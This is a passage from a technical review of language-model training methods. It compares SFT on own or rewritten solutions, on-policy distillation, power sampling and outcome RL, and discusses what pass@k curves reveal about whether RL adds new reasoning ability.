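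The result is surprising, because no sample was more than 50 updates old and the coding method OAPL did well with only two rounds of stored rollouts. On-policy SFT was also sensitive to other settings. When the researchers divided each solution's loss by its length, training collapsed after about 250 updates. Settings that work for fresh samples may therefore work poorly for older ones, which would exaggerate the effect of age.

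Tests of sampling temperature offer some independent support, because even the model's own current solutions disrupted training when their distribution differed from the one being trained. Training was stable at a temperature of 1, where a model samples tokens in proportion to its own probabilities. At 0.3 and 0.6, which favour the most probable tokens, the solutions became too short and accuracy fell. At 1.2 and 1.5, training did not converge.

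The models could already solve these problems, and training only had to favour the shorter of the solutions they were writing. Zhao and colleagues cite this existing ability as their reason for leaving out the average reward, which they consider more useful when a model still has to explore. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on fresh successes is enough to teach a new skill.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on vision-language models, which take both images and text, trained on school questions. One SFT arm copied correct solutions from a large teacher model, and another copied the model's own correct solutions. Averaged over six tests, the smaller model scored 48.5% with the teacher's solutions, 47.6% with its own and 48.1% with GRPO. The larger model scored 53.9%, 53.2% and 53.1%, respectively. The model's own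 solutions had no advantage here, but plain SFT did not trail GRPO either, so there was no gap between the two methods that the source of the data could explain.

### Rewriting demonstrations to suit the model

A student model's own solutions differ from a teacher's in both content and style. Two groups tried to separate the two effects by keeping the demonstrations' content while making the text more like what the student would write.

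Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, begin with a score for how well a token fits the model. If $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $x_t$ is the token in the data, the score is

$$\varphi_t=\log p_t(x_t)+H(p_t),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the model's average surprise at its own choices. On text that the model samples itself, the score averages zero. A token that surprises a confident model scores far below zero. Text made only of the model's most probable tokens scores above zero, so the score detects unexpected tokens and not every difference in style.

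The in-distribution fine-tuning (IDFT) loss gives each token the weight $p_t(x_t)^{\gamma_t}$, with $\gamma_t=e^{-\varphi_t}$. If the model assigns probability 0.1 to each of ten tokens, including the demonstrated one, the score $\varphi_t$ is 0 and the weight is 0.1. If it assigns 0.1 to the demonstrated token and 0.9 to one other token, the score is about −2 and the weight is less than one ten-millionth. IDFT therefore gives little weight to demonstrated tokens when the model confidently predicts a different one.

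Some unfamiliar tokens are worth learning, however. In a simpler version that dropped every token below a cut-off, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.7% on six mathematics tests with a cut-off of −1, 59.1% with −5 and 52.5% with −10. The strictest cut-off, −1, probably removed steps the model needed to learn.

The group's second method, Hinted Decoding, rewrites the demonstrations before training. The model predicts each next token twice, once with the reference answer in view and once without it. The method follows the prediction made with the answer when that prediction is confident, and otherwise gives more weight to the one made without it, on the theory that uncertain tokens mostly reflect style. The model then states its final answer without the reference answer in view. Faulty reasoning will usually produce a wrong final answer, so a filter can remove the solution.

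The researchers tested both methods on three 7-billion-parameter models: a base model, one tuned to follow instructions, and one trained for long reasoning. The scores are averages over three sets of competition problems:

| Training | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 33.5% | 43.6% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 23.9% | 30.1% | 39.4% |
| RFT, 16 attempts per problem | 23.6% | 34.2% | 42.7% |
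| Hinted Decoding, then SFT | 25.5% | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Hinted Decoding, then IDFT | 27.4% | 36.2% | 43.8% |

The source of the training solutions mattered most for the two models that already had a settled way of answering. SFT on another model's solutions lowered their scores by 3 to 4 points, while training with the same loss function on the new dataset raised them by 1 to 3 points. Not all of this difference is due to rewriting, because the new dataset kept the model's own solution wherever its first attempt was right. Zhang and colleagues did not run online RL, so these results don't measure how much of the gap to RL their methods close.

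Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, did include GRPO. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over complete solutions to a problem, and let $Z$ be the total probability it gives to acceptable ones. Among distributions that contain only acceptable solutions, the closest to the model is $p$ restricted to those solutions, which they call $p_C$. For any other such distribution $\pi$,

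$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_C)-\log Z.$$

The last term is the smallest distance from the model that an always-correct source can have. It is 1.2 if the model succeeds 30% of the time and 6.9 if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. The first term is the extra distance added when the source writes correct solutions differently from how the model would, and rewriting them can remove it.

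RFT already samples from $p_C$ by discarding failures, but that takes about 1,000 attempts per success if the model succeeds 0.1% of the time. Projection sampling starts with the expert solution instead. The model reads that solution and drafts its own version. The algorithm then cuts the draft at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest with the expert solution still in view, and accepts the new draft $x'$ in place of the old one $x$ with probability

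$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')}{\kappa(x'\mid x)}\Big/\frac{p(x)}{\kappa(x\mid x')}\right\},$$

where $\kappa$ is the probability of proposing one draft from the other. The rule favours drafts that the model might also have written without seeing the expert solution. If $p/\kappa$ is 0.1 for the new draft and 0.01 for the old one, the algorithm always accepts the new draft. If they are the other way round, it accepts the new draft one time in ten.

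The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, using the dataset's existing solutions as expert demonstrations:

| Training | Harder MATH problems | AMC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 13.3% | 57.9% |
| SFT on expert solutions | 24.3% | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 45.7% | 24.9% | 80.8% |
| SFT on projection-sampled solutions | 49.5% | 27.7% | 78.2% |
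| The same, then GRPO | 54.5% | 24.1% | 83.0% |

On the harder MATH problems, SFT's share of GRPO's gain rose from −51% to 127% when only the wording of the solutions changed. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers tuned every SFT run but left GRPO at default settings. The GRPO model also scored an oddly low 31.3% on MATH-500, which includes easier problems. The grader may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, in which case part of the difference between methods is formatting. On GSM8K, where the trained models score much higher, SFT on the rewritten solutions recovered 89% of GRPO's gain.

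The rewritten solutions also had to suit the particular student. When Karan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on solutions rewritten for Olmo, another 7-billion-parameter model, it did much worse than it did with any other method they tested. Clarity alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the rewritten solutions worked.

In chemistry, the source made less difference. SFT on GPT-5's solutions raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 34.3% to 61.8%, and SFT on the rewritten solutions raised it to 66.0%. GPT-5's unmodified solutions therefore gave 87% of the gain. Asking the model once to restate each solution in its own words gave 61.3%, so repeated sampling added nearly five points. However, by the paper's formula, rewriting one solution of the maximum length takes as many tokens as on the order of 100 complete attempts.

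### A teacher that grades the student's text

On-policy distillation leaves the writing to the student. At each update:

1. The student attempts a problem.
2. A teacher model reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given each token, based on everything the student had written so far.
3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities for each token.
4. It makes tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does more probable, and tokens that the teacher finds less likely less probable.

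The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Suppose that, when answering the mask problem, the student gives probability 0.6 to "6", 0.3 to "12" and 0.1 to "18". The teacher gives these answers 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. If the student writes "6", the term is $\log(0.6/0.02)\approx3.4$, a strong penalty. If it writes "12", the term is about −1.15, which acts as a reward. Averaged over the student's choices, the loss at this token is about 1.8.

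This average is the reverse KL divergence. It penalises the student for writing text the teacher would be unlikely to write, while SFT on the teacher's text penalises the student for giving low probability to what the teacher wrote. If the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student uses only one, the reverse KL is $\log 2\approx0.69$, so ignoring a good method adds little to the loss. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL makes outputs less diverse and gives unstable feedback where the teacher is uncertain.

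Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) builds on two 2023 papers, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* by Agarwal and others and *MiniLLM* by Gu and others. The company replicated the Qwen3 team's finding that on-policy distillation matched RL on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for RL. Those hours may describe the Qwen3 team's original runs and not the replication. The method also needs a stronger teacher, whose own training may have taken far more compute.

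On-policy distillation trains a student to match a teacher, as imitation does, but on the student's own outputs, as RL does, so it can help separate the effect of the training target from the effect of who produced the data. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SFT and GRPO on small Qwen3 models that solve mathematics, science and coding problems with a Python tool. The 4-billion-parameter teacher, itself trained with GRPO, averaged 61.6%.

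| Training | Who writes the attempts | Feedback | 0.6B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| SFT | others | the recorded tokens | 9.0% | 25.9% |
| GRPO | the student | the final result | 11.3% | 25.4% |
| On-policy distillation | the student | the teacher's view of each token | 20.0% | 36.3% |
| SOD | the student | both of the above, with adjusted weights | 24.2% | 43.0% |

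For the larger student, SFT and GRPO scored about the same, and on-policy distillation beat both by more than ten points. Neither training on the student's own text, as in GRPO, nor a dense imitation target, as in SFT, was enough by itself to reach that result. The comparison is not fully matched, because the SFT data held about 3,000 recorded attempts and the RL data held about 30,000 problems. GRPO also trained poorly here, as its models stopped exploring and using the tool over several steps.

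In plain on-policy distillation, a bad tool call by the student puts a wrong result into the transcript, and the teacher then has to judge text that follows from an error it would seldom have made. SOD addresses this by giving the teacher's feedback less weight at steps where the student and teacher disagree more. It measures disagreement at step $k$ as $d_k$, the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities, and multiplies the ratios $d_u/d_{u+1}$ over the earlier steps to get the weight. The product simplifies to $d_1/d_k$, apart from a small constant and a cap, so a step with four times the disagreement of the first gets a quarter of the weight.

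Ignoring the teacher entirely after the first tool error worked worse than weighting all steps equally, with averages of 31.9% and 34.7% respectively for the larger student. Students can evidently still learn from the steps after a mistake, as the theory behind DAgger would suggest. A stronger teacher was not always better. Under plain on-policy distillation, the smaller student had a lower average with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one.

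Several experiments used the student itself as the teacher, giving one copy the answer, a solution or a hint. In those, the student learns from its own text, but the teacher has no skills that the student lacks:

| Task and student | Before | SFT | Self-distillation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 0.6B | 12.2% | 9.0% | 15.9% | 11.3% |
| Tool use, 1.7B | 17.1% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Harder MATH problems, 3B | 31.5% | 24.3% | 26.7% | 45.7% |
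| Chemistry, 7B | 34.3% | 61.8% | 61.8% | – |
| Medical questions, 7B | 35.3% | 44.8% | 46.6% | – |
| Code repair, 30B | 38.5% | – | about 36% | about 48% |

The first two rows come from Zhong and colleagues and the next three from Karan and colleagues. Self-distillation did at least as well as SFT wherever both were tested, but fell far behind GRPO on the MATH problems and code repair.

The code-repair result comes from *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026). Their agent fixed compilation errors in large C++ projects. A repair counted as a success if the project compiled and a language model judged the change equivalent to the developer's. The distillation runs started from a model partly trained with GRPO. The teacher was a copy of the student that saw a hint about the developer's fix.

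In the run listed in the table, the student wrote the attempts. It became almost deterministic, and about 60% of its text edits succeeded, compared with 81% under GRPO. When the hinted copy wrote the attempts instead, the student learned to stop early, taking about 12 steps compared with the GRPO agent's 21. Li and colleagues argue that a few decisions, such as which edit to make and when to stop, determine whether a repair succeeds, and that feedback on every token spreads the training signal over many tokens that hardly matter.

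The implementation may have made this worse. It added up the disagreement over a whole attempt and subtracted the total from the reward before GRPO compared attempts. Every token in an attempt therefore received the same credit, and longer attempts tended to receive larger penalties. The one run that applied the teacher's feedback token by token soon diverged. The experiment is a reason for caution about self-distillation with hints, but it provides little evidence about learning from a stronger teacher. It also leaves open whether a teacher's feedback stays useful over much longer tasks.

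### Generalisation and forgetting

The case for training a model on its own data often rests on its performance outside the training task. As Karan and colleagues summarise the earlier work, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and others, 2025) found that models trained with SFT tend to memorise their training data, while those trained with RL generalise to new situations. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and others, 2025) found that the further fine-tuning moved a model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the more of its earlier abilities it lost. On this view, RL causes less forgetting because the model learns from samples close to what it already produces.

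Karan and colleagues tested whether SFT could have the same advantage with different data. The table gives changes in percentage points on the new task and, after the slash, on the older skills:

| Training | Chemistry | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert solutions | +27.5 / −7.7 | +9.5 / −24.4 | −7.2 / −3.3 |
| SFT on projection-sampled solutions | +31.7 / −1.1 | +10.5 / −8.1 | +18.0 / −0.2 |
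| Self-distillation | +27.5 / −2.9 | +11.3 / −9.6 | −4.8 / −1.8 |
| GRPO | – | – | +14.2 / −0.8 |

The source of the training data barely affected how much the model learned on medical questions, but it had a large effect on what the model lost. Plain SFT lowered the GSM8K score from 91.8% to 36.4%, while the rewritten data, which is close to the model's own style, lowered it only to 83.3%. The steep fall on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, may be due more to how the model writes its answers than to lost ability. The order was reversed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where plain SFT lowered the score from 68.7% to 61.4% and the rewritten data lowered it to 52.3%.

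These results weaken the claim that SFT itself causes forgetting, since models trained with the same loss on other data forgot much less. *PivotRL* also found that the damage from SFT varied greatly between training domains.

Lu and colleagues argue instead that RL generalises better because GRPO learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail, while SFT also trains on examples that are too easy or too hard.

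They tested this on recognising objects and on finding the object that a phrase describes. A training example was easy if the model answered it correctly in all eight attempts, hard if it failed in all eight, and medium otherwise. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs like those in training, and its average on four tests with unfamiliar pictures or phrases:

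| Training | Familiar photographs | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 93.7% | 57.6% |
| GRPO | 90.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 92.2% | 60.4% |
| SFT without the hard examples | 91.4% | 62.1% |

Hard examples caused most of the harm in the ablation that varied their share, although they made up only 13.5% of the data. In a separate experiment with equal amounts of data, training on hard photographs alone raised accuracy on familiar photographs by 7 points but lowered accuracy on artistic renditions of the same objects by 14 points. Hard examples also produced larger gradients, so each one changed the model more. GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply at times during training, which may explain part of its deficit.

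### Difficulty, failures and the source

Difficulty filtering and data source may not be separate explanations. Lu and colleagues define a hard example as one whose answer the model did not produce in any of eight attempts, so removing hard examples also removes the answers least like the model's own.

Chaudhry's experiment helps to separate the two because the model produced even the solutions to hard problems. Adding medium and hard problems to RFT's training set raised its score by 3.7 points compared with easy problems alone, which met the registered standard for an effect. Removing the problems that gave GRPO no learning signal did not help RFT. Hard problems therefore seem to do more harm when the solutions don't come from the model being trained, but this is tentative because the tasks differ so much.

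In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT on mathematics worked best with problems of intermediate difficulty, measured by the length of the reference solution. The best level depended on the model's ability and the amount of data, so a filter that suits one model may be wrong for another.

Learning from failures is easier to separate from the other explanations, because two methods can both train on fresh samples and differ only in whether they use the failures. In Samineni and colleagues' Countdown experiment, adding failures to fresh successes raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points. On-policy SFT did not use failures and still shortened reasoning better than ThinkPrune, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that failures matter more when the aim is better reasoning.

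### How much the source explains

Whether imitation helps at all often depends on who wrote the data. On the harder MATH problems, rewording the same solutions turned a 7-point loss into an 18-point gain. On AppWorld, SFT on reference programs was far worse than no training, while RFT helped. However, the reference programs also relied on information the agent did not have.

Training on the model's own text is not enough to match outcome RL, however. RFT recovered about a third or less of outcome RL's gain on Chaudhry's counting problems, AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified, even though the model wrote every solution it trained on. Methods that kept drawing new samples as the model trained, but discarded failures, recovered at least three quarters of the gain in most of the mathematics comparisons. The age of the samples is therefore a more likely explanation than authorship for most of the remaining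 gap, but the strongest evidence for this comes from comparing different studies. Within Chaudhry's experiment, extra rounds of sampling closed only part of the gap between RFT and GRPO.

The explanation also doesn't cover cases where the model lacks the skill or knowledge it needs. In these cases, imitation worked because the data came from a source other than the model being trained. The model learned chemistry well from GPT-5's solutions without any rewriting, and copying a teacher gave the web agents their first progress on WorkArena, where RL alone had achieved nothing.

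## Measurements with repeated sampling

Copying a teacher can give a model new skills. Researchers disagree about whether outcome RL can also do this or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. If RL adds only reliability, a developer could get the same answers by drawing many samples from the model as it was before RL and keeping a correct one.

### What a pass@k curve can show

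The usual test is to plot pass@k against k for the base model (the model before RL) and for the model after RL. At k = 1, the curve measures reliability. At large k, it measures how many problems the model can solve at all, because one success in hundreds of attempts counts as solving a problem.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. RL turns it into a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%, but the base model overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts per problem and solves practically everything at 256. RL has made the model reliable on some problems and unable to solve others. If RL had taught the model to solve problems the base model couldn't, the trained model would stay ahead even with many attempts per problem.

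However, repeated sampling has no natural stopping point. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts even a very weak model would eventually write a correct solution. "Can solve" therefore only means "solves within k attempts", and the answer can depend on k. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) stopped at k = 16, where RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters still clearly led their base models, and took the lead of one of them as a sign of new reasoning patterns. In the example above, a comparison that stopped at k = 16 would have ended two attempts before the base model took the lead.

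Lucky guesses are another problem. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess at random, but they can still reach the right number through a wrong argument. This is less of a problem for code, since a guess seldom passes a full set of tests.

The results for individual hard problems are also noisy. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so two evaluations of the same model will produce different lists of the problems it can solve.

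### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up with or overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

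In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a set called Omni-MATH. The table gives results on 821 other problems from that set and on the 500-problem version of MATH:

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
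| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled and pass@256 had barely changed. All six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished between 0.2 and 1.2 points above the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256. The researchers conclude that RL narrows what a model can solve, but their results show little narrowing until training was extended. Another 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points, or about 36 problems.

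Lists of the solved problems are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and an RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Among about 50 programming problems, another RL-trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, and missed four that the starting model had solved.

To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. The AIME sample is tiny, but neither check suggests that the base model catches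 up by guessing.

Less varied output could also lower the RL-trained model's pass@k at large k. When the researchers raised its sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

The paper's strongest claim is that the base model already contains every reasoning path the RL-trained model uses. Part of the evidence is that the base model gives high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, but that test used only two AIME problems with 16 solutions each. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored clearly above its base model at every k tested, so the curves can show new skills learned from a teacher.

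### Sharpening without training

If RL mostly shifts probability towards solutions that the base model already favours, a different way of sampling might do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw answers from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results:

$$p_\alpha(\mathbf{x})=\frac{p(\mathbf{x})^\alpha}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}'}p(\mathbf{x}')^\alpha}.$$

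With $\alpha=4$, the value they use, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature looks similar but sharpens each token separately. Their example has outputs of two tokens. The output "ab" has probability 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has 0. (These add up to 0.90, but only the ratios matter.) With $\alpha=2$, the choice of the first token works out as follows:

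| Sampling | Weight of starting with "a" | Weight of starting with "b" | Chance of "ab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 44% |
| Low temperature | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.50² = 0.25 | 39% |
| Power distribution | 0.40² + 0² = 0.16 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 | 56% |

Low temperature favours "b" because its two continuations have a higher combined probability, although neither is especially likely, while the power distribution favours "a" because it leads to the single most likely output. In a mathematics problem, "b" would be a natural-looking step after which the model gives no continuation a high probability.

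Computing the sum over all possible answers is infeasible, so power sampling approximates it. The algorithm generates text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier point, rewrites the text from there, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely both versions are under $p^\alpha$. It repeats this step ten times per block. Power sampling needs no verifier or expert solution. Projection sampling uses the same accept-or-reject scheme but shows the model an expert solution.

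The GRPO models in the comparison trained on MATH, so HumanEval, a programming test, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test, measure transfer. All scores are for one final answer per problem:

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
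| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% and 86% of GRPO's gain for the two models. Lowering the temperature, which any user can do without extra compute, recovered 67% and 54% on its own. The transfer results are less reliable, because the paper reports identical base scores for the two models on both HumanEval and GPQA. Karan and Du also tested Phi-3.5-mini, and power sampling beat GRPO on every test. But GRPO had raised that model's MATH-500 score by less than one point, so the result is stronger evidence about that training run than about RL in general.

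Power sampling also kept the variety that GRPO lost. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

This method requires extra computation for every answer. Writing $T$ tokens in blocks of $B$, with $N$ rewrites per block, takes about $NT/4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With $N=10$ and $B=192$, the multiplier is $10\times679/(4\times192)\approx8.8$ for the average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens. It grows with the length of the answer and would reach 40 at 3,072 tokens. The rewrites also have to run one after another, while best-of-n can draw all its samples at once.

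### Gains hidden by losses

A flat or falling pass@256 shows only the net change. RL could add new solutions while losing more old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this is what happens. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is outcome RL with an automatic checker.)

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. At $p=1/8$, pass@256 is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. A problem with even one success among eight rollouts therefore probably has a pass@256 close to 1, and more training on it can only make the model's solutions less varied. Yuan and colleagues call such training overtraining. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks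 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Of 976 problems from those two benchmarks and AIME 2025, the base model solved 711 within 256 attempts. The trained model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had missed, but failed on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes are luck. If $p$ has not changed, a single success among the two models' 512 attempts is equally likely to come from either model. Five successes would all come from the trained model only 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more correct answers, compared with 32 of the 152 lost ones. The losses are therefore well established, while most of the gains could be resampling noise. The other 120 lost problems had at most four successes in the base model's 256 attempts, so the losses were also concentrated on problems it rarely solved.

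In a further experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They read this as evidence that RL can extend what a model can solve. But a problem the model would solve within 256 attempts 99% of the time still has an 87% chance of failing eight in a row, so the model could already solve many of these problems given enough attempts. The training also consisted entirely of penalties, and Zhu and colleagues found that training on successes alone makes solutions much less varied. Part of the rise may therefore come from keeping samples varied on problems the model could already solve.

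The practical result is firmer. Yuan and colleagues built a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), that puts most of the weight on problems with few or no successes among the eight rollouts and skips those with four or more. On MATH-500 the scores were:

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5% | 76.2% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 81.7% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
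| BBG | 75.6% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 94.8% | 96.6% |

BBG scored about two points lower than GRPO on pass@1 but avoided GRPO's losses at large k. On two harder benchmarks, it also only matched the base model at k = 256, within 0.2 points. It was ten points ahead on AIME 2025, but that is a difference of three problems out of 30, and each method had only one training run.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes a mechanism for the losses. When each attempt at a problem has a $p=0.01$ chance of success, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Updates on other problems make the model generally more confident, and the rare correct solution can disappear before training has reinforced it. Zhou's remedy is to keep the model close to the base model on problems where all eight of the base model's attempts failed.

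This mechanism fits the counts from Yuan and colleagues, which are better evidence than Zhou's own. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 across all groups. Zhou's base scores and the first GRPO run's pass@1 and pass@256 also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although Zhou describes a different training set-up.

A third reply changes the training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sort problems by how many attempts the model needs to solve them. They choose 20 problems that need close to 256 attempts, the limit, or close to 32, fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to these, and then run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeat this cycle three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose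 by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary GRPO.

The largest reliable change was in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, whose pass@256 on MATH-500 rose from 73.6% to 88.0% with the curriculum but fell to 55.4% with GRPO alone. A teacher wrote some of the solutions, and the study has no arm that separates the teacher's contribution from the curriculum's, so the result does not show that outcome RL alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Some of the gain may also come from better formatting. One of the five models, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, started at only 15.2% pass@1 on MATH-500, and a score that low for such a model suggests unfinished or badly formatted answers.

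### Questions that need one search after another

Extra attempts may be a poorer substitute for training when a task requires several dependent steps. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of film X?", an agent must find the director before searching for the nationality. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether an agent succeeded within k attempts, each limited to T rounds of searching.

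They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, either by SFT on one constructed demonstration per question or by GRPO with a reward for the right answer. Half of the questions required comparing two things the agent could look up independently, and half required searches that depended on the results of earlier ones. The table gives results for 100 test problems of each kind, with up to five rounds of searching. The mathematics problems involved no searching and did not appear in training.

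| Test | Measure | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent searches | pass@1 | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| Dependent searches | solved within 64 attempts | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Independent searches | pass@1 | 18.6% | 39.8% | 27.8% |
| Independent searches | solved within 64 attempts | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Mathematics | solved within 64 attempts | 84 | 89 | 84 |

On dependent searches, the RL-trained agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extended what the agent could do, but the evidence is weak. The RL-trained agent solved five problems that the base model didn't, and failed one that the base model solved. If training made no difference, each of the six would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. SFT gained five mathematics problems and lost none, although it was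 trained only on search questions, so changes of this size can arise without relevant training. An earlier checkpoint of the same RL run, 150 steps before the end, solved only 78.

The difference between RL and SFT is better supported. The RL-trained agent solved nine problems that the SFT agent missed, and missed one that the SFT agent solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, though the researchers made several such comparisons and trained each model only once. The RL-trained agent's more varied searches may explain the difference. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried an average of 46 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 15 for the SFT agent.

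Better demonstrations might have led to a different result. A script generated the ones used here from the dataset's annotations, and each contained searches for the exact titles of the right paragraphs, which a real agent would not always know. AppWorld's reference programs have a similar flaw.

The RL-trained agent was also slightly less likely than the base model to answer a dependent question on its first attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). This is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics, and RL would not have helped a user who sees only one answer. RL also did not teach the agent to use longer chains of searches. Allowing a second search raised the number of problems solved within 64 attempts from 67 to 76 for the base model and from 71 to 80 for the RL-trained one, and further searches added at most one problem to either.

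### When best-of-n can replace RL

All of these curves assume that something can pick out the correct answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on GSM8K, then trained a verifier, an early outcome reward model, to pick out correct answers, using 100 of the fine-tuned model's solutions to each training problem. Best-of-100 with this verifier improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but generating 100 samples takes more computation than generating one from a model 30 times the size.

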